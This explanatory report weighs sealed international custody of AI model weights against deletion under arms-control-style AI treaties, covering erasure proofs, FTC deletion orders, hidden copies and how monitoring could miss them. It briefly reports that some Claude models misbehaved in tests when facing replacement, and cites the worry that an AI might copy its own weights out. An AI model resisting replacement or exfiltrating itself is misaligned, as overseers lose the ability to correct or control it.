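# Sealed international custody of AI model weights as an alternative to deletion

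## What would sealed custody of model weights replace?

Sealed custody is one way to handle the AI models that already exist when states agree to limit AI. A state or company, the depositor, would hand over the file that makes up a model. An international custodian would keep the encrypted file in storage that inspectors visit and no single party can open. The alternative is deletion, where the holder destroys the file and everyone else has to trust that no copy survives. Researchers have proposed several parts of sealed custody, mostly for other purposes, but no published treaty draft found so far contains all of them.

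Proposals to limit AI concentrate on models that do not exist yet. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals from 2023 onwards and found that most would regulate development above a compute threshold, a set amount of arithmetic used to train a model. The thresholds it lists range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). Such a rule can stop a future training run, but it does not affect models that have already been trained. Existing law does not close this gap either. The only binding international treaty on AI is a Council of Europe convention that opened for signature in 2024, and according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), it creates no obligations aimed at general-purpose models.

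### The file and the model

Current AI models are neural networks, which are very long calculations whose results depend on stored numbers called weights. An automated training process, rather than an engineer, sets the weights by adjusting them until the network performs well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) puts the number of weights in a large model at "hundreds of billions to trillions". The software that runs the model is small by comparison, and competent engineers can rewrite it, so anyone who has the weights and suitable chips can run the model.

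A file of model weights is easy to move. One trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, which fits on one drive. Rounding each weight to a single byte halves the size. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the top openly released models at around 1 terabyte.

A frontier model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips behind most AI computing) to train but only a few to run, Barnett writes. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would let people keep clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, without monitoring. They estimate that a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take two years on 16 H100s. But an H100 typically has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them have 1.28 terabytes, enough to hold a one-trillion-weight model at one byte per weight. An unmonitored cluster that is close to useless for training a forbidden model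 could therefore load a finished one within hours.

### Encryption and hashes

Encryption scrambles a file using a secret number called the key. Anyone with the key can decrypt the file and recover the original exactly. Without the key, the file looks like random noise, and guessing the key is infeasible because a standard 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Such a key is only 32 bytes long, so after a 2-terabyte file is encrypted, only those 32 bytes need to be kept secret. If the key leaks, however, a thief who can also reach the encrypted file can recover the original.

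A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 32-byte hash from a file of any size. Changing one weight in a trillion produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash or to reconstruct the file from its hash. A depositor could therefore publish the hash of a secret model without revealing the model, and an inspector could recompute it years later to check whether the stored file had changed. But the inspector could not tell from the hash what the file was to begin with, because any file has a hash, even two terabytes of random numbers.

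*Confidential Model Sharing Protocol for Distributed Transfer Learning and Blockchain-Governed Access* (2026), a design for passing models between organisations, combines tools of this kind. The owner encrypts the model and uploads it to a decentralised storage network but keeps the decryption key, so the network cannot decrypt it. The owner also uses a private key to add a digital signature, which recipients can check to confirm who published the file and that nobody has altered it since.

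Sealed custody would need the same tools, but the owner has to lose the ability to decrypt. The owner must therefore give up the key, which is split into shares held by several states. Encrypting a copy also leaves the original unencrypted, which is a problem for sealed custody but not for the sharing protocol.

### Three ways to treat existing models

A treaty could leave existing models in use under limits, require their deletion, or lock them away.

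The most detailed published draft agreement would let existing models stay in use. Scher and colleagues wrote it in November 2025 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, and it centres on the United States and China. It prohibits new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires monitoring of runs above 10²². Any further training of an AI that predates the agreement counts as "post-training", which has a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP. A company could keep running such a model and adjust it somewhat, but not train it much further.

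The drafters give a practical reason for this leniency. They estimate that by mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers have openly released the weights of many of them, so "it is not feasible to prevent people from using them", while preventing large modifications is feasible. This argument applies only to open weights, which nobody can recall once thousands of people have downloaded them. Custody, like deletion, is a remedy for closed models, because their weights sit on machines that the developer controls, where a treaty could at least try to reach them.

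Leaving models in use also depends on a judgement about how dangerous they are. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing AIs did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing the creation of superintelligence just by running, but they accept that this could change. Once somebody has trained a model that could cause catastrophe in use, or do much of the work of AI development, controls have to cover its use as well as further training. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, thinks this would mean consolidating and monitoring even small clusters, and that containment might then prove "prohibitively difficult". States would have the most reason to ask each other to give up models altogether once such a model exists.

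An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would have states prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above a threshold that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP. Because the ban covers possession, any company with a model above the threshold would hold it illegally from the day the treaty took effect. Yet the articles provide no way to dispose of these models. They include no list of models, no deadline, no witness to the deletion and no place to surrender the files. The self-reporting duty in Article V covers large concentrations of hardware, and the emergency plans in Article IV cover halting a training run or stopping a dangerous model from spreading, for instance by withdrawing online access to it. Miotti also expects the threshold to fall as algorithms improve, and each reduction would make more existing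 models illegal.

Under a ban on possessing model weights, holders would presumably delete them. But Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem", and if nobody can check for compliance, the ban depends on holders keeping their word.

The MIRI draft touches on stored weights in several articles but does not set up a place to keep them. Article IV requires developers to give the agreement's technical body checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) and the final model on request, but only for newly monitored training runs. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the text, has the same rule. Article V provides for the supervised and certified destruction of chips. Article XII, which covers sanctions and force against violators, lets such action end on the "verified surrender or destruction" of chip clusters or "ASI-enabling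 assets" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Weights might well count as such assets, but the definitions do not settle the question. Under Article XV, as MIRI's *Summary* describes it, a withdrawing state must give 12 months' notice, during which the agreement's governing bodies may take steps to ensure that it does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. Doing so would probably require asking about the weights on the state's servers.

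Work from 2026 still focuses on training and chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026), the proceedings version of the MIRI proposal, describes the same combination of training limits and chip tracking. No 2026 draft has turned up that requires states to declare or destroy the weights they hold, although a less visible one may exist.

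Sealed custody is therefore the option that no text provides for. It appeals partly because it suits temporary agreements. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that under most proposals to limit AI development, the restrictions would eventually end. A state that expects to resume development one day may be more willing to lock up an expensive model than to delete it.

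### Custody in five steps

The following sequence is an assembly of parts from different fields.

1. Declare. The depositor lists the models it holds above some compute threshold, says where every copy is, and supplies a hash of each file.
2. Check. Inspectors satisfy themselves that the file really is the declared model and not a weaker one, or junk.
3. Encrypt. A machine that all sides have examined encrypts the file and divides the key into shares, so that decryption takes a threshold of them, such as five of seven.
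4. Seal. The encrypted drives go into tamper-evident storage, built so that opening it leaves a trace, and the depositor erases its other copies.
5. Inspect. Inspectors come back to examine the seals and camera records. They recompute the hash of the encrypted file, which they can do without the key, and they keep looking for hidden copies, the ones that the depositor kept and did not declare.

The declaration has a close parallel in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which gives states 120 days to submit a register of their larger chip clusters, with locations, quantities and serial numbers, and requires updates at least every 90 days. A register of weights would be new, and harder to audit, because weights can be stored on a drive in a drawer, while a chip cluster takes up a lot of space and power. The draft also lets its technical body test models, which would be part of the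 check, but only models that developers train within the agreement's limits.

Dividing control over a model among several parties is an older idea. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls it "shared model governance" and describes two methods. Each party can hold a different portion of the weights, a proposal that dates to 2018, or the parties can encrypt the model so that reading its results requires everyone's key. Even the best methods for running an encrypted model are about a hundred times slower than normal, but custody avoids this slowdown because stored weights are not being run. Finke mentions a related scheme in which the signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. That scheme applies to working data centres, not stored weights.

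The ideas for sealed hardware come from people who want to prevent theft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for AI developers, would confine weights to "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that each sit inside a single building, and allow large transfers only on encrypted physical media. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank the field's needs. They ranked a tamper-proof "secure weight module", a purpose-built device to protect weights against theft or misuse, eighth in importance. Both designs are meant to protect the developer, but sealed custody must also guard against the developer, and Barnett points out that a developer could extract weights from secure hardware much more easily than an outsider could. The return visits have a precedent in nuclear safeguards, where the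 International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps material under seals and cameras.

In the fourth step, the depositor erases its other copies of the weights. Training alone leaves many of these, since developers run the weights on a large number of chips at once and save checkpoints along the way. Custody therefore replaces deletion only for the copy in the vault. The depositor must still delete every other copy, and it is no better able to prove that it has done so than under a treaty that simply required deletion.

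## Can anyone prove that no copy of a model remains?

An outsider can verify that a computer has erased its memory, as long as the outsider controls the computer's surroundings. No known method can verify that there is no copy of the same file on any other computer. This limit applies to both deletion and custody.

### How a device proves that it has erased its memory

Proofs of secure erasure come from work on cheap networked devices, such as sensors, that are too simple to run antivirus software. An owner who suspects malware in a sensor wants to wipe it, but can't trust a reply of "memory erased" because the malware may control what the sensor transmits. The proof therefore requires the device to fill its memory with new data. If a device has room for exactly one megabyte and can show that it is holding one megabyte of new data, it has no room left for anything old.

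Perito and Tsudik proposed the first protocol of this kind in 2010. It has two parties, the device and a trusted computer called the verifier. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, describe how it works:

1. The verifier generates as much random data as the device's memory can hold and sends it over.
2. The device writes this data over its old contents.
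3. The device computes a keyed hash, which depends on a key as well as on the data. The key is the last few bits that arrived.
4. The verifier, which kept the random data, does the same calculation and compares the two results.

Random data cannot be compressed, so the device cannot shrink it to make room for old files. Because the key arrives last, the device also cannot process the data as it streams in and discard each piece after use. It has to store everything until the end. A device that kept 100 bits of its old contents would be missing 100 bits of the random data, and its chance of guessing them correctly would be about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰.

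Trujillo-Rasua (2019), in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, defines erasure as secure if, at some step of every successful run of the protocol, the device holds the same data as the verifier and that data is as large as the device's entire writable memory. The verifier must therefore know the memory's true size. A device with an undeclared second memory chip could pass by filling only the declared one.

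Sending that much random data is slow over a weak connection. In 2011, Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs published a protocol in which the verifier sends only a short random seed. The device expands the seed into a series of values, each depending on earlier ones, that fills its memory. The verifier then asks for a few of the values and sets a short deadline. A device that stored the series can look them up in time, but one that didn't has to recompute them and answers too late. The work needed to build the series grows with the square of the memory size. Karvelas and Kiayias reduced that work in 2014, but they could prove only that their protocol erases 1/32 of the memory.

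All these protocols assume that the device gets no outside help. Otherwise it could forward the random data to an accomplice that computes the answer, and leave its own memory unchanged. Perito and Tsudik propose jamming the radio signals of every other device nearby. Trujillo-Rasua objects that attackers can bypass jamming and that it may be illegal on some radio bands, and proposes timing the replies instead. Signals take time to travel, so an answer from an accomplice beyond a set distance arrives late. Trujillo-Rasua proves that no protocol can withstand an accomplice at distance zero, but that a secure protocol exists for any distance above zero.

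### From eight kilobytes to a data centre

Gil-Pons and colleagues were the first to compare these protocols on real hardware. They connected each of three Texas Instruments microcontrollers (small, cheap processors) by Bluetooth to a laptop about a metre away that acted as verifier. They tested seven protocols with a range of hash functions, erasing 2 kilobytes on two of the chips and up to 8 kilobytes on the fastest. Erasing more risked overwriting memory that the test program needed.

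The protocols worked, but none was best in every setting. With the best hash function for each, running them on 2 kilobytes took 2.4 to 31.1 seconds on the two slower chips, and running them on 8 kilobytes took 1.3 to 29.7 seconds on the fastest. The table gives results for four of the protocols on the fastest chip.

| Protocol | Share of memory erased | Formal security proof | Resists distant accomplices | Time for 8 KB |
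|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik | all | no | no | 23.2 s |
| Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs | all | yes | no | 1.9 s |
| Karvelas and Kiayias | 1/32 | yes | no | 1.3 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, fastest version | 90% | yes | yes | 7.2 s |

The protocols that Bursuc and colleagues published in 2024 time the device's replies, so the device does not have to be isolated. They also include a formula for the chance that a cheating device passes. With 71 timed exchanges, an inspector can confirm that 90% of the memory has been erased, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. Raising the share to 99% would take hundreds of exchanges. The 10% left unconfirmed matters a great deal for model weights, because a tenth of a 2-terabyte drive is 200 gigabytes, enough for a smaller model, and a decryption key takes up only 32 bytes.

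A 2-terabyte drive holds about 250 million times as much as the largest memory in the experiment. With the same chip and Bluetooth link, Perito and Tsudik's protocol would need around 180 years to erase the drive. Data centres have much faster links, so speed alone would not rule the method out. At a site with one exabyte (a million terabytes) of storage and 1,000 links that each carry 10 gigabits per second, filling all the storage with random data would take a little over nine days.

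The inventory would be harder. Weights can be stored on drives and backup tapes, in servers' main memory and in the memory of AI chips, and the inspectors would need to know the true capacity of each. Solid-state drives also contain spare storage that only the drive's controller can reach. All the devices would have to be full at the same time, since otherwise one server could send the weights to another that had already been tested and retrieve them later. The site could have no outside connections and do no other work until the test was over. No published trial near this scale has turned up.

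Even a successful test would not rule out forensic recovery. Gil-Pons and colleagues point out that these protocols are meant to remove malware, not to stop a laboratory with physical access to the device from recovering old data. A state that wanted its model back could afford such a laboratory.

### Destroying the key or the drive

Encryption makes erasure faster. If a drive has only ever held encrypted data, destroying the key makes all of it unreadable at once. Many modern drives encrypt everything under an internal key and replace that key when the owner gives the erase command, which takes seconds instead of hours.

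But the inspector now has to believe that nobody kept the key. A 32-byte key is 64 characters in hexadecimal, so it fits on a slip of paper, and a determined engineer could memorise it. The inspector also has to believe that the weights were never stored unencrypted anywhere else. Running the model normally requires decrypting them, so every group of chips that has run it has held a readable copy in memory.

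Physical destruction is more convincing. Inspectors can check each drive's serial number against a list and watch the drive go into a shredder or a furnace. They do not have to trust the drive's software or know about its spare storage, and no laboratory can recover data from molten metal. Gil-Pons and colleagues accept that methods involving physical access can give high assurance but consider them too slow to use on large numbers of cheap devices. A treaty would cover far fewer sites and protect something far more valuable, so the cost of the drives would hardly matter. MIRI's draft treaty provides for supervised destruction of chips, and inspectors could destroy drives in much the same way.

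### Copies that are not on the list

Overwriting a drive, destroying a key or shredding a drive can prove something about the device in front of the inspector, but not about a copy made earlier and kept elsewhere. A link that carries 10 billion bits per second can copy a two-terabyte model in about 27 minutes, or 13 minutes if each weight is stored in one byte instead of two. Inspectors who arrive the next morning can supervise the complete erasure of every drive on the depositor's list without learning whether someone took another copy home. Nuclear inspectors have an easier starting point because nobody can duplicate plutonium.

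Tamper-proof logs kept throughout training would help, but they would not prove that no copy remains. Barnett points out that someone could still extract the weights through a side channel, which means reading data from physical traces such as a chip's power use. Barnett also notes that a state might delete every copy and still be unable to convince others that it had.

Containing the weights from the start is more promising. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using strong security to keep weights from leaving a data centre and then monitoring the data centre closely, though their purpose is to track every running copy of a model in use. If such containment were in place before training began, inspectors would have some basis for saying how many copies exist. They would not have that basis for the models that prompted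 the agreement, since those weights could have left the data centre before monitoring began.

### How regulators have checked deletion

The closest precedent comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency that has ordered companies to destroy models since 2019. The remedy, which lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement, is meant to stop companies from profiting from models they trained on illegally collected data. *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Sokler, Hecht and colleagues, 2024) lists five such settlements, from Cambridge Analytica in 2019 to the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023.

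Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, is an example of how the FTC checks compliance. Under the *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, the company had 90 days to destroy any model it had developed with its users' biometric data, such as face images. It then had to confirm this in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The agency could demand further sworn reports and records at 10 days' notice, interview staff who agreed to talk, and send investigators posing as customers. It also kept its ordinary legal powers to compel evidence. But the order did not provide for an engineer to search the company's computers for remaining copies.

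A year later the company, by then called Paravision, filed its compliance report. On deletion, it added one sentence of its own, saying it had "timely submitted written statements" confirming that it had deleted the required data. That part of the report includes no erasure method, number of copies or outside check. Sokler and colleagues take the report as proof that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms. That is quite possible, but the report proves only that the company told the agency it had carried out the deletion.

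In a similar case, the diet company WW and its subsidiary Kurbo had to destroy models built with children's data and confirm it in a sworn statement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022). The most recent example involves Clarifai, an AI company that received photos from the dating site OkCupid in 2014 to train facial-recognition models. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that after the FTC settled with OkCupid, Clarifai certified to the agency in April 2026 that it had deleted the data. The company also told the office of a member of Congress that it had deleted any models trained on the data. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, and there is no sign that the company's statements were false. But Clarifai had received the photos almost twelve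 years earlier, and it did not respond when Reuters asked how many models it had deleted and how long they had been in use.

There may not be many more cases to learn from. In March 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures". Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* described his remarks as a sign that the agency might stop using them.

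Sworn statements make sense within one country because lying under oath is a crime, violating the order can bring civil penalties, and a disgruntled employee can go to the authorities. A company also has limited reason to risk this for a facial-recognition model it could replace. But a government that hides a strategically important model faces no court that could jail its officials for perjury, and its employees may see keeping the secret as a patriotic duty.

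### Why custody leaves the same gap

Suppose other states think there is a 20% chance that a depositor has a hidden copy. This and later numbers are illustrative. Inspectors then witness the complete deletion of everything the depositor declared. How much should that reassure the other states?

If 20 of 100 depositors in this position are cheats, all 100 will still pass the inspection, because the cheats' hidden copies are somewhere else. The chance that a depositor who passed is cheating is therefore still 20%. It would also be 20% if the inspectors had instead witnessed a perfect deposit into a sealed vault. Under Bayes' rule, evidence changes a probability only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than under the other, and here honest depositors and cheats are equally likely to pass an inspection or make a perfect deposit.

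A party that has secretly kept a copy can delete its weights or hand them over and still use the model, while an honest party that deletes its weights loses the model. Cheats may therefore be more willing than honest parties to go through with the inspection, so a rival that readily agrees to deletion or custody has not shown that it is honest.

Evidence from outside the inspection can separate the two groups. Suppose intelligence agencies or whistleblowers have a 30% chance of exposing a hidden copy within a year and never accuse an honest party. They would catch 6 of the 20 cheats in the first year. Of the 94 depositors left with a clean record, 14 would be cheating, so a clean year lowers the chance of a hidden copy from 20% to about 15%.

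The value of further clean years depends on why the first search failed. If every remaining cheat faces a 30% risk of exposure each year, five clean years reduce the chance that a hidden copy remains to about 4%. But suppose half the cheats are careless and face a 60% risk each year, while the other half hide their copy where nobody will ever find it. After one clean year, the chance is about 15% in both cases. After five, almost all the careless cheats have been caught but none of the careful ones, so the chance levels off at about 11%. The second case is probably closer to the truth, because a drive in a safe uses no power, needs no staff and can stay there for years.

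Even 30% may be too high. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to check compliance with rules on AI, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They consider these three the most readily available, but unclear in their effectiveness, which depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal the accomplices are and how well they lie. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about whistleblower programmes and interviews, which they think are likely to work for a wide range of claims.

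Both assessments mainly concern large projects. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Such activities would involve many engineers and suppliers, any of whom might talk, but one or two people can hide a drive. Exposure becomes more likely once a cheater starts to use the hidden copy, because that requires chips, electricity and more people who know about it.

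### What a hidden copy is worth when computing is monitored

A few surviving copies may not matter much, because weights do nothing until someone loads them onto chips, and chips are much easier to find than files. Barnett notes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. Anyone who kept a secret copy would need one of these centres to serve millions of users, run thousands of AI researchers in parallel or train the model further. Some models also become more capable when they use more computation for each answer, but Barnett suggests that dangerous amounts of such computation might be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor.

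This is a good argument for large-scale use, provided the monitoring works. Baker and colleagues believe that states could eventually verify how large data centres use their chips, but they warn that cheats will probably be able to get around the technical methods until substantial further research is done.

Monitoring designed to catch training can miss a finished model. Scher and Thiergart discuss dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry text but not the much larger flow of data needed for distributed training. This makes it hard to train a new model across the site, but a hidden model would still run normally inside a single group.

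Compute accounting has a similar weakness. Operators keep a register of what their chips have done, inspectors verify it, and the operators then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. But 16 chips are enough to run a hidden model, and in a data centre with 100,000 chips they are only 0.016% of the total. An error that small would not matter in a check on large training runs. To catch a hidden copy, inspectors would have to know, for nearly every chip, which model it is running, and Scher and Thiergart say that monitoring all running copies of a model is difficult.

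Some chips are also outside the monitored sites, including the small clusters that the MIRI draft exempts. Barnett adds that smuggled chips and those in secret military data centres may escape tracking altogether. How much harm a small cluster could do depends on the model. A few copies on 16 chips would add little to the danger if it comes from mass use, such as automating a large part of the economy or of AI research, but one small team with one cluster might be enough if the model can design a pathogen or find ways into critical computer systems.

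Monitoring also stops helping when the agreement breaks down. A state that expels the inspectors can load a hidden copy within hours in data centres it already owns, whereas a state that gave up every copy has to recover the weights from custody, retrain the model or distil a replacement from another model's outputs. A hidden copy therefore shortens the breakout time, which is how long a party that quits an agreement needs to regain the forbidden capability. A government might keep a copy for this reason alone and never run it while the agreement lasts, and monitoring its chips would then not reveal the copy.

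### Openly released weights

Once a developer has released a model's weights openly, neither deletion nor custody can recall them, so there is no point in asking how likely a hidden copy is. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop the spread if the developer had shared the weights only with a limited group, but that it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody in the group had made further copies.

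Theft creates the same problem but is harder to see. Even if a depositor truthfully declares every copy it knows of and hands over or destroys them all, a foreign intelligence service may still be using a copy it stole years earlier. Proof that the depositor kept nothing therefore can't rule out copies held by others.

A blacklist of hashes would not help much either. Inspectors could search computers for files whose hashes match those of known models, but anyone could evade the search by changing a single weight, which changes the file's hash and leaves the model working as before.

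Published models also limit what custody of closed models can achieve. If a freely available model is almost as capable as the one in custody, sealing the better model withholds only the difference in capability. States that want custody to matter would have to agree on it before a comparable model becomes public. Barnett rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, and rates developing one the same way, even if the developer never releases it.

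## What is gained and risked by keeping weights instead of destroying them?

A depositor can hide a copy as easily under custody as under deletion, so the two options differ only in what happens to the declared copy. Custody preserves that copy, and somebody may use it again. How much this matters depends on who obtains it, when, and how much better it still is than the models everyone else can run by then.

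### Leaving a way back

States may be more willing to sign an agreement they can undo. Finke reviewed eight arms-control and environmental agreements and found that none sets criteria for deciding when the whole treaty has achieved its purpose and can lapse. They mainly cover states that want to leave early. Finke thinks states will want that option even more in an AI agreement, because their view of the risks and benefits may change quickly. A government with no lawful way out is more likely to cheat or refuse to join.

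Finke's own proposal assumes that China and the members of NATO agree to cap training compute for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for raising the cap. If the parties cannot agree on those conditions in time, they can extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could also leave early on four months' notice, citing extraordinary events. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so if a country outside the agreement started building one, the signatories could resume work in time to stay ahead. The MIRI draft is much stricter and requires 12 months' notice. MIRI explains that a departing state would have to spend that time helping to neutralise its chip clusters and other assets useful for superintelligence, and would still face sanctions or sabotage if it then raced ahead.

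Finke does not discuss stored weights. A state that left the agreement after deletion would regain only the right to train, but after custody it might also expect to recover its old model, which is worth most to the country that was ahead. Finke took American models to be about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If both countries sealed their best models and the agreement later collapsed, the United States would recover its lead along with its model. If both had deleted them, both would restart from the same openly released models, and the Americans would keep only the part of their lead that comes from data, software and expertise. The United States therefore has a reason to prefer custody and China a reason to prefer deletion, so custody would make signing easier for the United States but perhaps not for China.

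### Research, accidents and a company's promise

Investigators may need an old model to explain an accident. Logs can show what the model did, but investigators would have to run it to test whether it would do the same thing again. Retraining is a poor substitute because training is partly random, so a second run on the same data would normally produce different weights.

Investigators can't use a sealed file until somebody opens it, and each opening is a chance to copy it. Researchers could run many tests before sealing the weights and keep the results. Those results would answer the questions they had already thought of, but an accident tends to raise new ones.

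One leading developer has already promised to keep its old models. In Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company undertook to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of future models that it uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave four reasons:

- Some of its Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.
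- Some users value particular models.
- Researchers still have a lot to learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones.
- Models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences, which the company called its most speculative reason.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, described Anthropic's steps as "beyond anything I've seen at other AI labs". *Model weight preservation*, an essay on the welfare of digital minds, supports the precedent but argues that storing weights probably does little for a model directly.

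Anthropic has since gone further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying users, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company did not promise the same for other models, because the cost of keeping models in service rises roughly in proportion to their number.

A treaty that required developers to delete certain models would force Anthropic to break its promise to preserve their weights. Sealed custody would honour part of the promise because the weights would survive. But the company also wanted to keep "the ability to make past models available again", which sealed custody is meant to remove. The promise also adds to inspectors' work, because a developer that keeps every retired model has more files to declare.

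### The case for destroying them

Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, objects to Anthropic's promise on safety grounds. A model might turn out to be dangerously good at designing biological weapons, hacking or improving itself, and the company might have to shut it down in a hurry. Haggstrom argues that keeping the weights could then be "unacceptably reckless", because an outsider might steal them or an AI might copy them out.

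Encryption weakens this objection, since a thief who takes a sealed drive also needs enough key shares to decrypt it. But the protection has to last as long as the agreement, and Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades. If the chance of losing both the file and the key were, for illustration, 1% a year, the total risk would be about 5% over five years and 26% over thirty. Any constant yearly risk grows in this way, while a destroyed file carries no such risk.

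A state could also seize the vault, as some states have taken back other sealed items. Any party that recovers a working model this way shortens its breakout time and can use the model to help build a better one.

Keeping weights would also affect politics while the agreement lasts. Finke warns that developers who expect a limit to lapse could spend the waiting time preparing to expand, and that an expiry date gives lobbyists a target. Companies might also work to satisfy, on paper, the conditions for loosening the limit, while opponents might stage AI incidents to keep it in force. The owner of a sealed model would have more to gain from lifting the limit, because a single vote could restore an expensive asset. Deletion removes that asset, though the owner would still profit from being allowed to train again.

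### How quickly a sealed model loses its value

The arguments on both sides depend on how hard the model is to replace. One way to replace it is to retrain it, repeating the original process with the same kind of data, software and computing power. The table shows how long the computation alone would take for three models. The estimates of training compute come from Epoch AI, a research group, which labels those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. The chip speed is derived from the MIRI draft's estimate that 16 H100 chips need two years for 10²⁴ FLOP.

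| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | 100,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 16 hours | 68 days | 12 years |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 8 days | 2 years | 130 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 58 days | 16 years | 1,000 years |

Real projects take longer because they also involve data preparation, failed runs and further training. Even so, a superpower with 100,000 free chips would save perhaps a few months by recovering its old weights, while a group with 1,000 chips would save years. Theft by a small state or criminal group is therefore a stronger reason to destroy weights than withdrawal by a superpower, as long as the superpower still has its chips. For the same reason, a superpower gives up less than it might think by agreeing to deletion.

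The other way is distillation, which means training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's answers to a large number of questions. This can give the weaker model much of the stronger one's ability with far less computing than the original training took. It requires either access to the stronger model or a collection of its past answers. Custody and deletion both cut off access, but neither removes answers that people have already saved. Developers try to stop rivals from collecting such answers, and Anthropic reports cutting the rate of distillation by more than 90%.

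The gap between open and closed models gives a rough idea of how long a sealed model would stay ahead. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each leading open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the real gaps longer.

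Other measures also give longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the same group, Barry put the cybersecurity lag at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide to what a sealed model would still be worth.

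If training continued elsewhere at this pace, a model as capable as one sealed today would be free to download within about three to ten months. After that, neither the owner nor a thief would gain much by getting hold of the sealed model.

### What a halt on training changes

Open models catch up because developers keep training new ones. If an agreement stopped large training runs, a three-month lead over open models would last as long as the halt, and the best model in the vault on the first day might still be the best in the world ten years later.

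A cap on compute alone would not completely stop AI progress. Finke expects better data and algorithms to keep improving models under a cap. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to become more capable over time, possibly much more, and would therefore restrict research on algorithms too. The better those restrictions work, the longer the sealed weights will stay valuable and attractive to thieves.

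Scarce chips would also make a stolen model more valuable over time. MIRI argues that countries outside the agreement would be unable to replace their AI chips as they wore out and became obsolete. Retraining would then become harder for them each year. Some of a stored model's abilities would still become outdated. For example, its knowledge of software flaws becomes less useful as engineers fix them, but its knowledge of biology does not age in that way.

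Stored weights have the most strategic value if the agreement collapses suddenly, the situation the treaty is supposed to prevent, because they are then the quickest way back to the frontier. If states instead lift the limits after ten years because they have learned to build AI safely, they will probably want to train new models with the new methods, and the old weights will mainly interest researchers.

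### The smallpox stocks

Governments have argued for four decades over a similar choice: whether to keep or destroy the live smallpox virus. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). The last known natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Two laboratories are still authorised to keep the live virus: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and VECTOR, a Russian state research centre in Koltsovo.

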